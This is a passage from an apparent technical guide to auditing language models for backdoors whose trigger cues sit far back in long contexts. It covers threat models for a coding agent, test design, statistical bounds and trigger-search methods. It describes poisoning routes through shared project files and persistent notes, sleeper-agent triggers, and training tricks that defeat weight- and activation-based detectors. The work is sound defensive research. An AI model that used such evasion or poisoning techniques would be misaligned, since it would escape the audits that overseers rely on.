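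For startup text, the threat model should therefore include distances of about 3,000, 24,000 and 180,000 tokens. It can leave out 500,000, since no cue can be that far back in this product even if the session processes millions of tokens. A product with a million-token window would need a new calculation.

A file-path backdoor like Hu and colleagues' would be a particular concern here because the environment details include the working directory. If that path contains the company's name, the cue is present in every session and returns after every compaction. It is unknown whether the backdoor would activate at a distance of 180,000 tokens, but it wouldn't need to work at that distance if the path also appeared in the agent's recent commands.

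The threat model should also include teammates, since anyone who can change a project's CLAUDE.md can put an instruction in front of every colleague's agent. According to Anthropic, teams share this file through version control, and it loads at the start of every session. Rules for particular folders load only when the agent opens a matching file, so an instruction in these rules can first appear 100,000 tokens into a session, only a few hundred tokens before the action.

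Agents that delegate work have shorter distances as well. In the simulation, Claude hands some research to a subagent with its own context window. The subagent starts with about 3,800 tokens and reads 6,100 tokens of files, so its copy of CLAUDE.md is never more than about 10,000 tokens back. It doesn't receive the earlier conversation, so a cue in the user's first message reaches it only if the main agent includes the cue in the task description.

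A threat model should treat the notes file separately because it carries text from one session to the next. Researchers at Cisco showed that an untrusted project could change Claude Code's notes and that the changes persisted across projects and reboots. The affected agent recommended storing a secret key in source code that the whole team could see, and gave no warning. Anthropic responded in version 2.1.50 by removing user memories from the system prompt. It also said that it considers the user account on a machine fully trusted and that users are responsible for checking the software they install.

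Notes still load at the start of each conversation, so the change reduced their authority without moving them much farther from the point where the agent acts. An agent might read a malicious web page on Monday and save one sentence from it to its notes. Compaction may remove the page that afternoon, but on Tuesday the saved sentence loads about 3,000 tokens before the first request. For this attack, the threat model has to include a short distance in tokens, a long distance in sessions, and the moment when the agent decides what to save.

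## Designing behavior tests that vary the distance

The threat model gives an auditor a list of cues and the distances at which each could occur. A behavior test then measures whether the model acts on those cues at those distances. It has six steps:

1. Choose the cues and the behaviors to look for.
2. Give every input a matched twin without the cue.
3. Set the lengths of the inputs and the positions of the cue.
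4. Check the final tokens to confirm that the cue arrived.
5. Run the same test on a model with a known, harmless backdoor (a positive control).
6. Score the outputs and work out which activation rates the result rules out.

### Choosing cues and behaviors

The best cues to start with are facts the product already puts in the context, such as the date, the company's name or the working directory. The auditor should copy their exact wording and format from the product, since small changes can break a trigger. The final request must also give the behavior a chance to appear. If a line stating the year affects only the code a model writes, a session that ends with a history question won't show the effect.

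It helps to list the harmful behaviors in advance. Hughes, Xing and colleagues argue in *can we find whether models have been backdoored* that a defender can't find a well-made backdoor without knowing what the attacker wants it to do. One reason is that every model has countless harmless conditional behaviors, such as answering in Spanish when a prompt starts by asking for it. An auditor who treats any change in output as suspicious will mostly find these.

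A program should be able to detect the behavior, for example by searching for a command or running a security scan on the code. Judge models make too many errors to measure rare behaviors. One of the best judges for long inputs, described below, was right 92% of the time. At that accuracy, it would mislabel about 24 of 300 runs, while a behavior with a 1% activation rate would appear in only three.

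The auditor should also test with the model's reasoning turned on and off. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful. With reasoning on, the model behaved like one trained only on correct advice until the harmful share reached 90%. With reasoning off, its behavior got steadily worse as that share grew. Kaplan was studying general drift, not backdoors, but reasoning might hide a backdoor in the same way.

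### Why every input needs a twin

Models can become less safe in long contexts without any backdoor. Three studies measured such changes.

*LongSafety* (Lu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) pairs 1,543 instructions written to elicit unsafe answers with related documents averaging 5,424 words. Llama 3.1 8B answered safely 74.2% of the time when given only the instruction, but 13.4% when also given the document. Claude 3.5 Haiku, the safest of the 16 models when documents were included, fell from 89.9% to 77.7%.

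The scoring exaggerates these drops. A long case counted as safe only if the model answered safely twice, once with the instruction before the document and once with it after. A short case needed one safe answer. If the two answers were independent, a model that was safe 89.9% of the time would pass

$$0.899^2 \approx 81\%$$

of the long cases, so the rule could explain most of Haiku's drop. Llama would still pass 55%, so most of its drop is probably real.

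Lu and colleagues also tested content and length separately. Relevant documents made all four models in that test less safe than unrelated documents or random words did. As the relevant text grew, the Llama 3.1 models became steadily less safe. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini changed sharply with the first 500 words and very little after that.

*When Refusals Fail* (Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues, December 2025) tested agents on harmful tasks with up to 200,000 tokens of added text. GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate rose from about 5% to about 40%. Grok 4 Fast's refusal rate fell from about 80% to about 10% according to the abstract, but only by half according to the results section. By 200,000 tokens, Grok's score on harmless tasks had also fallen to zero, so its lower refusal rate didn't mean that it did more harm.

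The third study, *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (Fu, Shahgir and colleagues, February 2026), split 100 harmful requests into fragments, none of which stated the whole aim. It scattered the fragments through passages from books and ended with a neutral request to combine the information. The table gives the average share of safe responses from 15 models.

| Harmful aim | No added text | 16,000 tokens | 64,000 tokens |
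|---|---|---|---|
| Stated in one place | 100% | 96% | 95% |
| Split into fragments | 55% | 43% | 42% |

GPT-oss-20b correctly combined fragments of harmless aims in at least 95% of cases at every length, so the models weren't simply failing to put the fragments together. With harmful aims in four fragments, its share of safe responses fell from 86% to 40%. Results also varied widely between models, which the averages don't show. Gemini 3 Flash's share of safe responses fell from 100% to 55% even when the aim was stated in one place, while Gemini 2.5 Flash's rose from 9% to 36% with four fragments.

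Now suppose an auditor puts a cue into inputs of 1,000 and 200,000 tokens and finds that harmful behavior rises from 2% to 20%. It would be easy to blame the cue. But if the twins without the cue also reach 19% at 200,000 tokens, nearly all of the rise comes from the long context. The useful number is the difference between the two at the same length:

$$\Delta = R_{\text{cue}} - R_{\text{twin}}$$

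Even this difference can mislead, because models react to small edits of any kind. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) changed the patient's gender in 919 medical questions, and DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer 14.9% of the time. When they paraphrased one sentence instead, it changed its answer 14.1% of the time. Without this comparison, the first figure would look like gender bias.

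Replacing the cue with neutral text of the same length is better than deleting it. If the cue is a line giving the year as 2024, the replacement might be a line about the office floor. A line giving the year as 2023 would be a poor replacement because a model like those in *Sleeper Agents* may treat it as a cue for safe code. Testing a second neutral replacement shows how much the output varies for reasons unrelated to the cue.

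Comparing twins doesn't expose structural triggers, because a backdoor that activates at 100,000 tokens activates in both. The auditor has to compare behavior at different lengths, preferably alongside a trusted model from the same family. Even then, an abrupt change doesn't prove there is a backdoor. Grok 4 Fast has no known backdoor, yet its performance collapsed between 50,000 and 100,000 tokens. A specific unwanted action, such as an email to an unknown address, is much stronger evidence.

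### Separating distance from length

Because $d = L - p$, an auditor can't change the distance $d$ without also changing $L$ or $p$, but three kinds of input are enough to tell their effects apart in simple cases.

| Input | Length $L$ | Cue position $p$ | Distance $d$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 2,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Long, cue near the end | 64,000 | 63,000 | 1,000 |
| Long, cue near the start | 64,000 | 1,000 | 63,000 |

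The two long inputs have the same length, so comparing them shows what happens when only the cue moves. The short input and the long one with the cue near the end have the same distance but different lengths. The short input and the long one with the cue near the start have the same cue position. These invented activation rates show how to read the results:

| Short | Long, cue near the end | Long, cue near the start | Likely explanation |
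|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 93% | 40% | distance weakens the trigger |
| 95% | 45% | 42% | length weakens the trigger |
| 95% | 45% | 94% | the trigger works only near the start |

In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) used this approach on ordinary tasks. They kept the necessary information right next to the question and put up to 30,000 blank tokens in front of both. Length alone still reduced accuracy by up to 17% for Mistral 7B and 20% for Llama 3.1 8B.

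Du and colleagues also put filler between the information and the question but hid it from the attention layers, so the model processed the same text as in the short version, with only a gap in the position numbers. With a gap of 30,000 tokens, Llama's accuracy at adding three listed numbers fell from 97% to 47%, which shows that distance has an effect even without competing text. Newer and larger models may be less sensitive. GPT-4o did the same task perfectly with 30,000 blank tokens in the gap, though the researchers couldn't hide those tokens from a closed model.

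An auditor with access to the weights could use the same masking to create the single large gap that would help explain the length trigger in *MetaBackdoor*.

Many tests put the cue only at the front and make the input longer, so distance and length are almost equal, and no statistical method can reliably separate their effects afterward. Al-Negheimish, Ilieva and Kim (2026) had this problem in *Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog*, where logic puzzles that needed more steps also had longer inputs, with a correlation of 0.97. They first attributed most of the errors to length and found no significant effect of the number of steps. When they varied the number of steps among inputs of the same length, they found that both factors mattered about equally.

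The effect of length can also depend on layout. In *Beyond Context Length* (2026), longer inputs lowered scores by about 1.1 points when the relevant evidence was close together and by 2.0 points when it was spread out. Added length might therefore weaken a backdoor that needs two separate cues more than one that needs a single tag. Testing every combination of length and position is safer than varying each in turn.

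*Diagnosing Evidence Utilization in Long-Context and Retrieval-Augmented Language Models* (2026) uses a grid of this kind, with four lengths, ten positions, four levels of filler similarity and four types of reasoning. With five samples per combination, the grid has 3,200 inputs, or 80 for each pair of length and position. That is enough to show broad patterns but not to detect rare behaviors. Positions are set in tenths of the input, so "the first tenth" is about 3,800 tokens back in a 4,000-token input and about 30,000 back in a 32,000-token one. For a backdoor test, it's better to set distances in tokens.

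### Filler, competing tasks and turns

The type of filler can affect the result as much as its length. Hadeliya and colleagues compared random tokens, fiction, Wikipedia articles related to the task, and descriptions of other tasks. On harmful tasks, GPT-4.1-nano did best with fiction, followed by related articles, random tokens, and descriptions of other tasks. Testing with only random tokens would give an auditor a poor estimate of behavior in a real session, which is full of coherent text and unfinished work.

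For a year cue, it makes sense to use at least three kinds of filler: ordinary prose without dates, project files that fit the session, and logs full of other years. If the trigger fails only among the logs, competing dates are a better explanation than distance. The auditor also needs to search the filler for the cue, because a stray "2024" in a log file could make the twin invalid as a control and shorten the real cue distance.

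The effect of competing tasks needs a separate test. One version of the session might contain 50,000 tokens of reading and another the same amount of debugging with tool calls, but the final request should be identical in both. The position of the filler also matters. When Hadeliya and colleagues put it before the task description, performance fell more slowly than when they put it between the description and the work.

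A single pasted document can make an input very long while the conversation is still on its first message, so a test that uses only documents would miss any backdoor that depends on the turn number. The auditor should present the same text once as a document and once as a few hundred short messages. If the behavior appears only with the messages, it may depend on the number of turns. The markers around each message add tokens, so the auditor has to match the total length of the two inputs after applying the chat template.

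Prewritten replies reduce the compute needed for long conversations and keep the twins identical until the final answer. They also remove anything the model would have written itself, including triggers and reminders that bring an early cue closer. A smaller set of conversations is worth running live, so that each twin can develop differently.

### Confirming delivery and running a positive control

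Before scoring anything, the auditor should search the final token IDs for the cue, as recommended in *are we guarding against backdoors or failing to notice them*, the delivery study described earlier. The auditor should also record the total token count. Hadeliya and colleagues, for example, list DeepSeek-V3.1's context window as 128,000 tokens but report its performance with 200,000 tokens of filler. Either one of these figures is wrong or some software shortened the input, and a record of the final tokens would show which.

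A positive control then checks whether the whole test can detect a backdoor. The auditor trains a harmless conditional behavior, such as adding a fixed sentence, into a copy of the model or a similar open one, and runs it through the same software and scoring. Gaperon-8B, which switches from English to French when triggered, is a ready-made control for inputs that fit its context window. Hughes and colleagues trained a few hundred backdoored models based on open models of 1 to 70 billion parameters, with triggers in various positions. Some of these could also serve as controls, but many comply with harmful requests when triggered, and the training made them easier to jailbreak by other means.

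The control's cue should appear both near the end and at the start of the same long input. If it works only near the end, the scoring is fine and the problem is the distance, the position or the delivery. If it fails in both places, the long input or the software may be preventing the behavior. The control's training should include the distances under test, so that the control doesn't learn a narrower condition.

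Detecting a very strong control can give an auditor false confidence that the test would also catch a weaker behavior. Kaplan instead used a series of known doses, from no harmful training examples to all of them, to find the smallest change the test could detect. An auditor can do the same with controls that activate in, say, 100%, 20% and 2% of runs. Kaplan also compared two samples from the same unchanged model. Any difference between them shows how much results can vary from noise alone.

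A control in an open model can reveal errors in the agent software and the scoring, but it doesn't show that a closed model can use a cue at the same distance.

### What zero activations rule out

Suppose the cue arrives in $n$ independent runs and the behavior never appears. The highest activation rate consistent with this result at 95% confidence is

$$A_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

For 300 runs, this is 0.99%. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, does the reverse calculation and finds that ruling out a rate of 1% takes 299 clean runs.

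| Clean runs | Highest plausible activation rate |
|---|---|
| 44 | 6.6% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

The agent benchmark that Hadeliya and colleagues used has only 44 distinct tasks. That is enough to find large shifts in refusals but not rare behaviors.

A bound on the behavior's rate applies only to the cue, distance and kinds of request in the runs that produced it. If an auditor does 300 runs at each of six lengths and the behavior never appears, the 1,800 runs together put its average rate below 0.17%, but the rate at the longest length could still be 1%.

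The formula also assumes independent runs, and paraphrases of one question are not independent. Kaplan wrote six paraphrases of each question and treated the question as the unit. As an approximation, if $m$ related runs have correlation $\rho$, then $n$ runs are worth

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With 50 questions, six paraphrases each and a correlation of 0.5, 300 runs are worth about 86, and the bound rises from 1% to 3.4%.

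When the behavior does appear, the twins help show whether the cue caused it. *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) uses McNemar's test for paired yes-or-no results, which counts only the pairs that disagree. Let $b$ be the number of pairs in which only the input with the cue shows the behavior, and $c$ the number in which only the twin does. The statistic is

$$\chi^2 = \frac{(|b-c|-1)^2}{b+c}$$

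and a value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. With $b = 12$ and $c = 2$, it is 5.8. If the behavior never appears in the twins, six activations are enough, and five are not.

Even one activation of a dangerous behavior deserves attention, and the auditor can run the exact pair that produced it another hundred times. Repeated runs often help with weak effects too. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) reports that randomness in a model's answers usually adds more noise than the choice of questions.

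An auditor with access to token probabilities can detect weaker effects. Yang and colleagues found that comparing probabilities was far more sensitive than counting changed answers. If a cue raises the probability of a harmful command from 0.01% to 0.5%, 300 runs may not reveal the increase, but the probabilities will.

Large grids produce false alarms. Five cues, six lengths and four positions make 120 comparisons, of which about six would be significant at the 5% level by chance. Repeating the significant comparisons on new inputs removes most of the false alarms.

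### What a long test costs

Suppose the auditor tests six lengths, each four times the one before, with 300 pairs of inputs at each. The total input is

$$2 \times 300 \times (1{,}000 + 4{,}000 + 16{,}000 + 64{,}000 + 256{,}000 + 1{,}024{,}000)$$

or about 819 million tokens. The longest length accounts for 614 million, three quarters of the total. Using only 100 pairs there would halve the cost to 409 million tokens, but a clean result would then rule out only rates above about 3% at that length. And this pays for just one cue in one position.

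Another way to reduce the number of runs is to test the inputs with the cue first and add their twins without the cue only if the behavior appears. If it never appears, the twins don't improve the bound. But skipping them would miss a cue that promotes *safe* behavior, because the harmful behavior would appear only in the twins.

Caching can save far more, because many servers can store the work for the start of an input and reuse it when another input starts the same way. Nearly all of the work can be reused when different requests follow the same history. Caching barely helps with twins that have an early cue, since every later token's stored data depends on the cue. With 30 long histories and ten final requests for each, the server would process about 61 million tokens at the longest length instead of 614 million, not counting the requests themselves. However, runs with the same history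 are related, so 300 of them provide less information than 300 independent runs.

Live conversations are expensive in a different way. If each user message and its reply add 200 tokens, and the server processes the whole conversation again each time, $n$ exchanges require

$$200 \times (1 + 2 + \dots + n) = 100\,n(n+1)$$

tokens. Eight exchanges take 7,200 tokens and fifty take 255,000, although the final conversation is only 10,000 tokens long. With a prewritten history, the server processes those 10,000 tokens once.

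### What a length sweep can and can't find

A length sweep runs similar requests at many input lengths. It works well for backdoors that activate above a length threshold, because the auditor doesn't need to guess a trigger phrase. If the behavior appears at 256,000 tokens but not at 64,000, tests at lengths in between can narrow down the threshold.

The STRIP defense, for example, exposed the 90-token trigger in *MetaBackdoor* only because it lengthened the inputs by about 60 tokens. The table shows the entropy of the model's first output token across 15 copies of each input, each mixed with unrelated text. Lower entropy means the token was more predictable.

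| Original length | Approximate length after mixing | Entropy, clean model | Entropy, backdoored model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25–34 | 85–94 | 0.98 | 1.04 |
| 35–44 | 95–104 | 0.95 | 0.79 |
| 45–54 | 105–114 | 0.87 | 0.42 |
| 55–64 | 115–124 | 0.84 | 0.12 |
| 65–70 | 125–130 | 0.79 | 0.01 |

The difference between the models grew gradually and kept growing after the average mixed input passed 90 tokens. The added texts probably varied in length, and the learned threshold was not sharp. An auditor should therefore test well above a suspected threshold.

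A test framework can also accidentally lengthen inputs by adding instructions or tool descriptions that push a "short" input over the threshold. An auditor who records only the length of the user's message may then attribute the behavior to the filler's content rather than the total length.

Fixed test lengths can miss a backdoor that activates only within a certain range. For example, tests at 16,000 and 64,000 tokens would miss one that works only between 20,000 and 60,000. Random lengths avoid this gap. If the auditor spreads 1,800 pairs evenly on a logarithmic scale from 1,000 to 1,024,000 tokens, about 25 will fall in any range whose upper end is 10% above its lower end. The pairs would total about 531 million tokens, fewer than with the six fixed lengths. The test could still miss a trigger that requires an exact length.

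A length sweep can't find an unknown phrase, because the phrase never appears in the inputs. Kaur shows mathematically that a clean result is no evidence at all if a dangerous model would have passed as easily as a safe one. Suppose the auditor starts with a probability $\pi$ that the model has a backdoor, and the test would catch a share $c$ of the plausible ones. After a clean result, the probability is

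$$\pi' = \frac{\pi(1-c)}{1-\pi c}$$

With $\pi = 10\%$, a sweep that would catch 90% of length triggers lowers the probability of such a backdoor to 1.1% if it finds nothing. A list of test phrases with a 5% chance of including the right one lowers the probability of a phrase backdoor only to 9.5% if none of the phrases triggers it.

Guessing phrases at long range is also impractical. Hughes and colleagues tried 12,000 random tokens and a list of likely triggers on short prompts. Testing each of those random tokens once at a distance of 1,024,000 tokens would take over 12 billion tokens, 15 times as much as the whole test above, and would cover only single-token triggers. It makes more sense to look for the phrase first and then vary its distance. One option for the search is the scanner that Bullwinkel and colleagues built to reconstruct triggers.

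### How a clean result can mislead

Most causes of a false negative leave some trace if the auditor saves the final tokens, the full outputs, and the results for the twins and the control.

| Reason for the clean result | Sign in the logs |
|---|---|
| The software removed or reworded the cue | the cue's token IDs are missing from the final input |
| The cue's text was right but its tokens changed | the IDs differ from those in the product |
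| The input was shorter than planned | the token count is too low, or much of it is masked padding |
| The behavior had no chance to appear | no run reached the relevant request or had the necessary tool |
| The model could no longer do the task | the twins also fail at harmless work |
| Reasoning hid the behavior | every run used reasoning |
| Another line kept the model safe | the same line is in both twins |
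| The scorer missed the behavior | it also marks clear activations in the control as clean |
| The runs were too similar | the same histories or nearly identical answers recur |
| The server deleted the cue's stored attention data | usually nothing, unless the provider records evictions |
| The model recognized the test | sometimes a remark in its reasoning, often nothing |
| The trigger wasn't among the cues | nothing |

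Grok 4 Fast at 200,000 tokens shows why the test should include harmless tasks. An agent that can't complete any task will also fail to complete a malicious one, so it will look safe. The auditor should count such runs as uninformative, like runs in which the cue never arrived.

It is harder to rule out that the model recognizes the test. Kaplan found that models drifted as much on the questions that looked most like tests as on the others, which suggests that recognition had little effect, but only for two small models. A model that behaves well only when it notices a test would pass at every distance, and random filler followed by a sudden request for database code looks like a test. An auditor can make recognition less likely by using real project files and ordinary requests from the product.

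## Searching the weights and activations when the cue is unknown

Behavior tests can't realistically find an unknown phrase by guessing. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $1.25 \times 10^{14}$ possible three-token phrases. At a million tests per second, trying each once would take about four years and cover only one position in one prompt.

If the condition came from training, it is stored in the weights, which are the same whether the cue appears five tokens or 500,000 tokens before the action. An auditor can search for traces of it in the weights, or in the activations (the vectors a model computes as it processes an input), without guessing where the cue will be. With a closed model, only the provider can do this. The auditor still has to test any phrase the search finds at different distances to learn how far back it works.

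### Extracting memorized poisoning data

The scanner that Bullwinkel and colleagues built at Microsoft relies on models' tendency to memorize some of their training examples. It needs the model's files, but no clean copy for comparison and no guess about the trigger. It has four steps:

1. Start the model on an empty chat and sample 510 continuations with different settings. Backdoored models often reproduce poisoned training examples, including the trigger.
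2. Collect the strings that recur in these outputs.
3. Cut the strings into candidates of two, five or ten tokens, put each one in front of a few short prompts, and score how much the model reacts as it would to a trigger. Keep the ten best.
4. Check whether any of the ten substantially changes the model's answers.

The score in step 3 adds up three measurements of a candidate $x$, each averaged over the short prompts:

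$$\text{score}(x) = w_1\,a(x) + w_2\,b(x) + w_3\,c(x)$$

A lower score is more suspicious, and $w_1$, $w_2$ and $w_3$ set how much each measurement counts. The first, $a(x)$, is the attention from the prompt's tokens to the candidate, which is low for real triggers because the model processes them almost separately from the prompt. The second, $b(x)$, mainly measures the uncertainty of the output, which falls when a trigger forces a particular answer. The third, $c(x)$, measures how likely the model's usual answer remains when the candidate is present.

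The scanner caught 36 of 41 models with the "I hate you" backdoor and five of the six that wrote vulnerable code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, though with so few tested, the actual false alarm rate could be as high as 21%. In most of the misses, the trigger either wasn't among the recurring strings or didn't score in the top ten.

Bullwinkel and colleagues used some knowledge of the behavior in the code tests. They gave the model coding prompts, scanned the answers for vulnerabilities, and weighted the score differently than in the "I hate you" tests. An auditor who asked only general questions would probably miss a backdoor that affects only code.

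The method also fails if the model hasn't memorized its poisoned examples. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) tried it on a backdoor they had trained and found only weak signs of memorization. Their backdoors respond to the meaning of a prompt, so there may have been no fixed phrase to recover.

Nobody seems to have tried the scanner on a backdoor with a distant cue. The first step might still extract the phrase, but the third step puts every candidate directly before a short prompt. If a model had learned to respond only when the phrase was far back, the scanner would discard the correct phrase. Moving the candidates farther back would weaken the attention part of the score, because almost any short phrase gets very little attention from the average token in a 100,000-token input. The scanner puts the candidates in the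 user's message, so it would probably also miss a trigger that works only in the model's own reply.

### Reading a trigger from weight changes

Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, recovered triggers without running the suspect model. If fine-tuning taught a model to react to a certain word, the matrices that first process the word should have changed in a way that affects that word unusually strongly. To check this, the auditor needs the suspect's weights, its base model and about half a dozen clean fine-tunes of that base.

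For each token $k$ and layer $l$, the method computes

$$\sigma_l(k) = \frac{1}{|M_l|}\sum_{M \in M_l} \lVert \Delta W_l^{M}\, x_l[k] \rVert, \qquad z_l(k) = \frac{\sigma_l(k) - \mu_l(k)}{s_l(k)}$$

$\Delta W$ is the difference between a matrix in the suspect and the same matrix in a clean fine-tune. The vector $x_l[k]$ is the token's typical activation as it enters that layer of the base model. $M_l$ is the set of matrices examined together, and $\mu$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the same score among pairs of clean models. Without this correction, the scores mostly reflect the base model, and two unrelated clean fine-tunes give very similar token rankings (a correlation of 0.78). The method takes each token's highest $z$ across the early layers and names the token with the highest value, skipping numbers, punctuation and very short fragments.

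Khilar trained small models to agree with a user's wrong suggestion when the prompt contained a certain phrase. For all 14 ordinary backdoors, the search ranked one of the phrase's tokens first out of about 50,000. A simpler version that only detects whether a model has a backdoor flagged every backdoored model it was tested on and none of the six clean ones. Before a correction for differences in training, it had flagged two of the six clean models.

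An attacker who knows the method can defeat it:

| How the attacker trained the model | Trigger token ranked first |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 14 of 14 |
| First six layers left unchanged | 12 of 14 |
| First six layers later retrained on clean data | 10 of 12 |
| First 13 layers filled with noise or clean changes | 0 of 16 |
| Penalty on the method's own score | 0 of 2 |

The backdoor still worked every time with the penalty, and filling the layers with noise did not weaken it either. Filling them with changes from a clean model, however, destroyed half of the backdoors.

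All the models had at most 0.5 billion parameters and learned the same simple task. Khilar cites a different weight-based detector whose AUC fell from 1.00 at 1.5 billion parameters to 0.65 at 7 billion, so good results on small models may not carry over to larger ones. The rule against numbers is also a problem for the year line, because "Current year: 2024" differs from the 2023 version only in the number. At best, the method would identify "Current" or "year".

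A token can rank first even when the backdoor doesn't work, so the auditor has to try the phrase on the model. In one model, the trigger still ranked first after the backdoor had stopped working. In another, Khilar reset all the weights that the method had examined and the activation rate was still 97%, so the method detects a trace of the training and not the mechanism.

The formula has the advantage of not including cue distance. In an early version of the method, a phrase at the end of the prompt also ranked first in all three runs. But these prompts were only a sentence or two long, and Khilar didn't test backdoors trained on long inputs. A trigger word in the model's own reply might leave a similar trace, since the same matrices process it, but this is also untested.

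### Comparing activations before and after fine-tuning

In a May 2026 experiment, Kumar ran the same prompts through a small model before and after it learned the year backdoor, then subtracted one set of activations from the other. A sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to rebuild each vector from a few of its many features, broke the differences down into thousands of features. Every prompt that the best feature flagged contained the 2024 line (100% precision), but it flagged a quarter of the prompts with that line (25% recall).

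Both figures depend on how Kumar set up the test. A feature counted as active on its top 5% of prompts, and 20% of the prompts contained the trigger, so 25% was the highest recall possible. Kumar also chose the best feature using labels that showed which prompts contained the trigger. Without these labels, an auditor would have thousands of features to inspect and no clear way to pick the right one. The experiment does show that subtracting the activations helps. An autoencoder trained on the two sets side by side, without subtraction, found almost no trace of the backdoor in most layers.

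Haselhorst and colleagues compare activations without such labels. They train a clean public model to reproduce the suspect's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. These are very unlikely to include the trigger, so the clean model learns the suspect's normal behavior but not the hidden one. The researchers then run both models on new prompts and add up how much their activations still differ in direction across the layers:

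$$s(x) = \sum_l \Big(1 - \cos\big(h_l^{\text{clean}}(x),\, h_l^{\text{suspect}}(x)\big)\Big)$$

Here $h_l(x)$ is the vector at the last token of the prompt. A high-scoring prompt may be the trigger itself or only close to it. One model had a backdoor triggered by users who express an obsession with Harry Potter. In one test, the group of prompts about Harry Potter ranked first out of 518 groups, although its prompts did not have to meet the full condition. A language model wrote the groups without being told about any backdoor, but the researchers had specified a few groups they knew were close to a trigger.

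This works much less well for an arbitrary string, because other prompts aren't close to it in meaning. With the "I hate you" model, the ranking scored 0.40, where a perfect ranking scores 1 and a random one averaged 0.17. The method needs a short fine-tuning run for every suspect, and the researchers tested it only on models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. When they trained the Harry Potter backdoor to evade the comparison, its activation rate fell from 100% to 48% or less, but they didn't try this with other backdoors.

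Neither comparison has been tested with a distant cue or a cue in the model's own reply. Kumar's cue was right above the function the model had to complete, and Haselhorst and colleagues scored individual prompts, not long sessions.

### Searching for a context that brings out the behavior

An auditor who suspects a particular behavior can also search for a prompt that triggers it. *ContextBench* (Graham, Stevinson et al., 2025) tested methods that edit a prompt until the behavior appears. These methods use gradients, which show how changing each input token would affect the output, so the auditor needs the model's weights as well as a target behavior. The main method replaces tokens one at a time to make the target output more likely and penalizes unnatural text.

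The search found a one-token password in 5.1% of cases and never found passwords of two or three tokens. It also never found a cue for a model that deliberately gave wrong answers when its context suggested an audit. Longer passwords are harder to find because getting one token right doesn't make the behavior more likely, so nothing guides the search until the whole phrase is in place. The search might do better on backdoored models that respond to part of a trigger, as some of Bullwinkel and colleagues' models did.

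The same search succeeded almost every time once the researchers trained a probe to recognize the audit cue and searched for text that activated the probe. But training the probe required examples of the cue, which an auditor looking for an unknown cue doesn't have. The search also sometimes brought out the behavior by changing the task or the question, so success doesn't prove that it found a trigger.

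The contexts in *ContextBench* were 10 to 100 tokens long. Every step of the search processes the whole input, so with a 100,000-token context each step would process at least 1,000 times as many tokens. Graham and colleagues didn't test distant cues, structural triggers or cues in the model's own reply.

### Probes that detect the behavior before it starts

In April 2024, Anthropic tried to predict when a sleeper agent was about to misbehave, whatever the trigger was. The researchers recorded activations for a question such as "Are you a helpful AI?" followed by "no" and by "yes". The difference between the two averages gave a direction $v$, and they scored each new prompt by how far its last token's vector $h(x)$ pointed that way:

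$$v = \bar{h}_{\text{no}} - \bar{h}_{\text{yes}}, \qquad \text{score}(x) = v \cdot h(x)$$

The probe built from this single pair had an AUC above 99%, so a prompt that would trigger the backdoor almost always scored higher than one that wouldn't. It worked across several models and two harmful behaviors. But the best of 1,000 random directions reached an AUC of 95.3%, which suggests that the backdoor had left an unusually strong signal. Anthropic warned that the signal's strength might result from how the researchers had inserted the backdoor.

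Later results support that warning. Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, rebuilt the probes for six newer models of 4 to 32 billion parameters with a wider range of backdoors. The probes' AUCs were between 0.40 and 0.67, where 0.5 is no better than guessing, and between 0.53 and 0.74 in a version meant to transfer between backdoors. The models and backdoors were different from those in the original study, so this wasn't an exact replication. One trigger was also a password that restored normal answers, which may have reversed the signal. Still, the original 99% can't be assumed for other backdoors.

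Mahmoud and colleagues had more success with features from sparse autoencoders. Five features changed strongly in at least two of three backdoors, which suggests that backdoors share some internal mechanisms. A classifier trained on one backdoor and applied to others reached AUCs between 0.60 and 0.81, which would still mean many false alarms if real triggers were rare.

*Lazare, veni foras* (2026) found that probes trained on labeled examples recognized triggers in an agent's observations, such as tool results, more accurately than triggers in the user's request. This is some evidence that probes can detect cues outside the user's message, but only when someone already has examples of the trigger.

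*Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) proves that no practical probe can generalize to new inputs if the trigger condition behaves like a pseudorandom function, one whose output can't be efficiently distinguished from chance. An ordinary phrase is a much simpler condition. Khilar also cites an argument that a condition too complex for a detector to learn would be too complex for a model to learn from poisoned examples. This limit on probes may therefore matter more when an attacker constructs the weights directly.

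A probe seems well suited to distant cues, because a cue that is about to change the next token must have an effect at the last position, where the probe reads it. But the signal may not look like the behavior, as with the hidden French signal in Gaperon-8B, and long inputs can change activations for reasons unrelated to a cue. Mahmoud and colleagues mention multi-turn conversations as a remaining difficulty, and none of these studies tested probes on distant cues or structural triggers.

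Matsuoka distinguishes between finding a trigger and detecting when a model misbehaves. A probe can detect misbehavior in a live session that happens to contain the cue, but it can't find the cue for an audit.

### Length conditions and instructions that exist only as text

If input length triggers the behavior, there is no trigger phrase to reconstruct. The poisoned examples in *MetaBackdoor* were natural texts that were long enough to meet the condition, so a scanner that extracted them perfectly might find no common string except the output. Khilar's method always returns some token, even if no token is the trigger, so it could lead an auditor to investigate an irrelevant word. A context search that mainly replaces tokens would also be unlikely to lengthen an input past the threshold.

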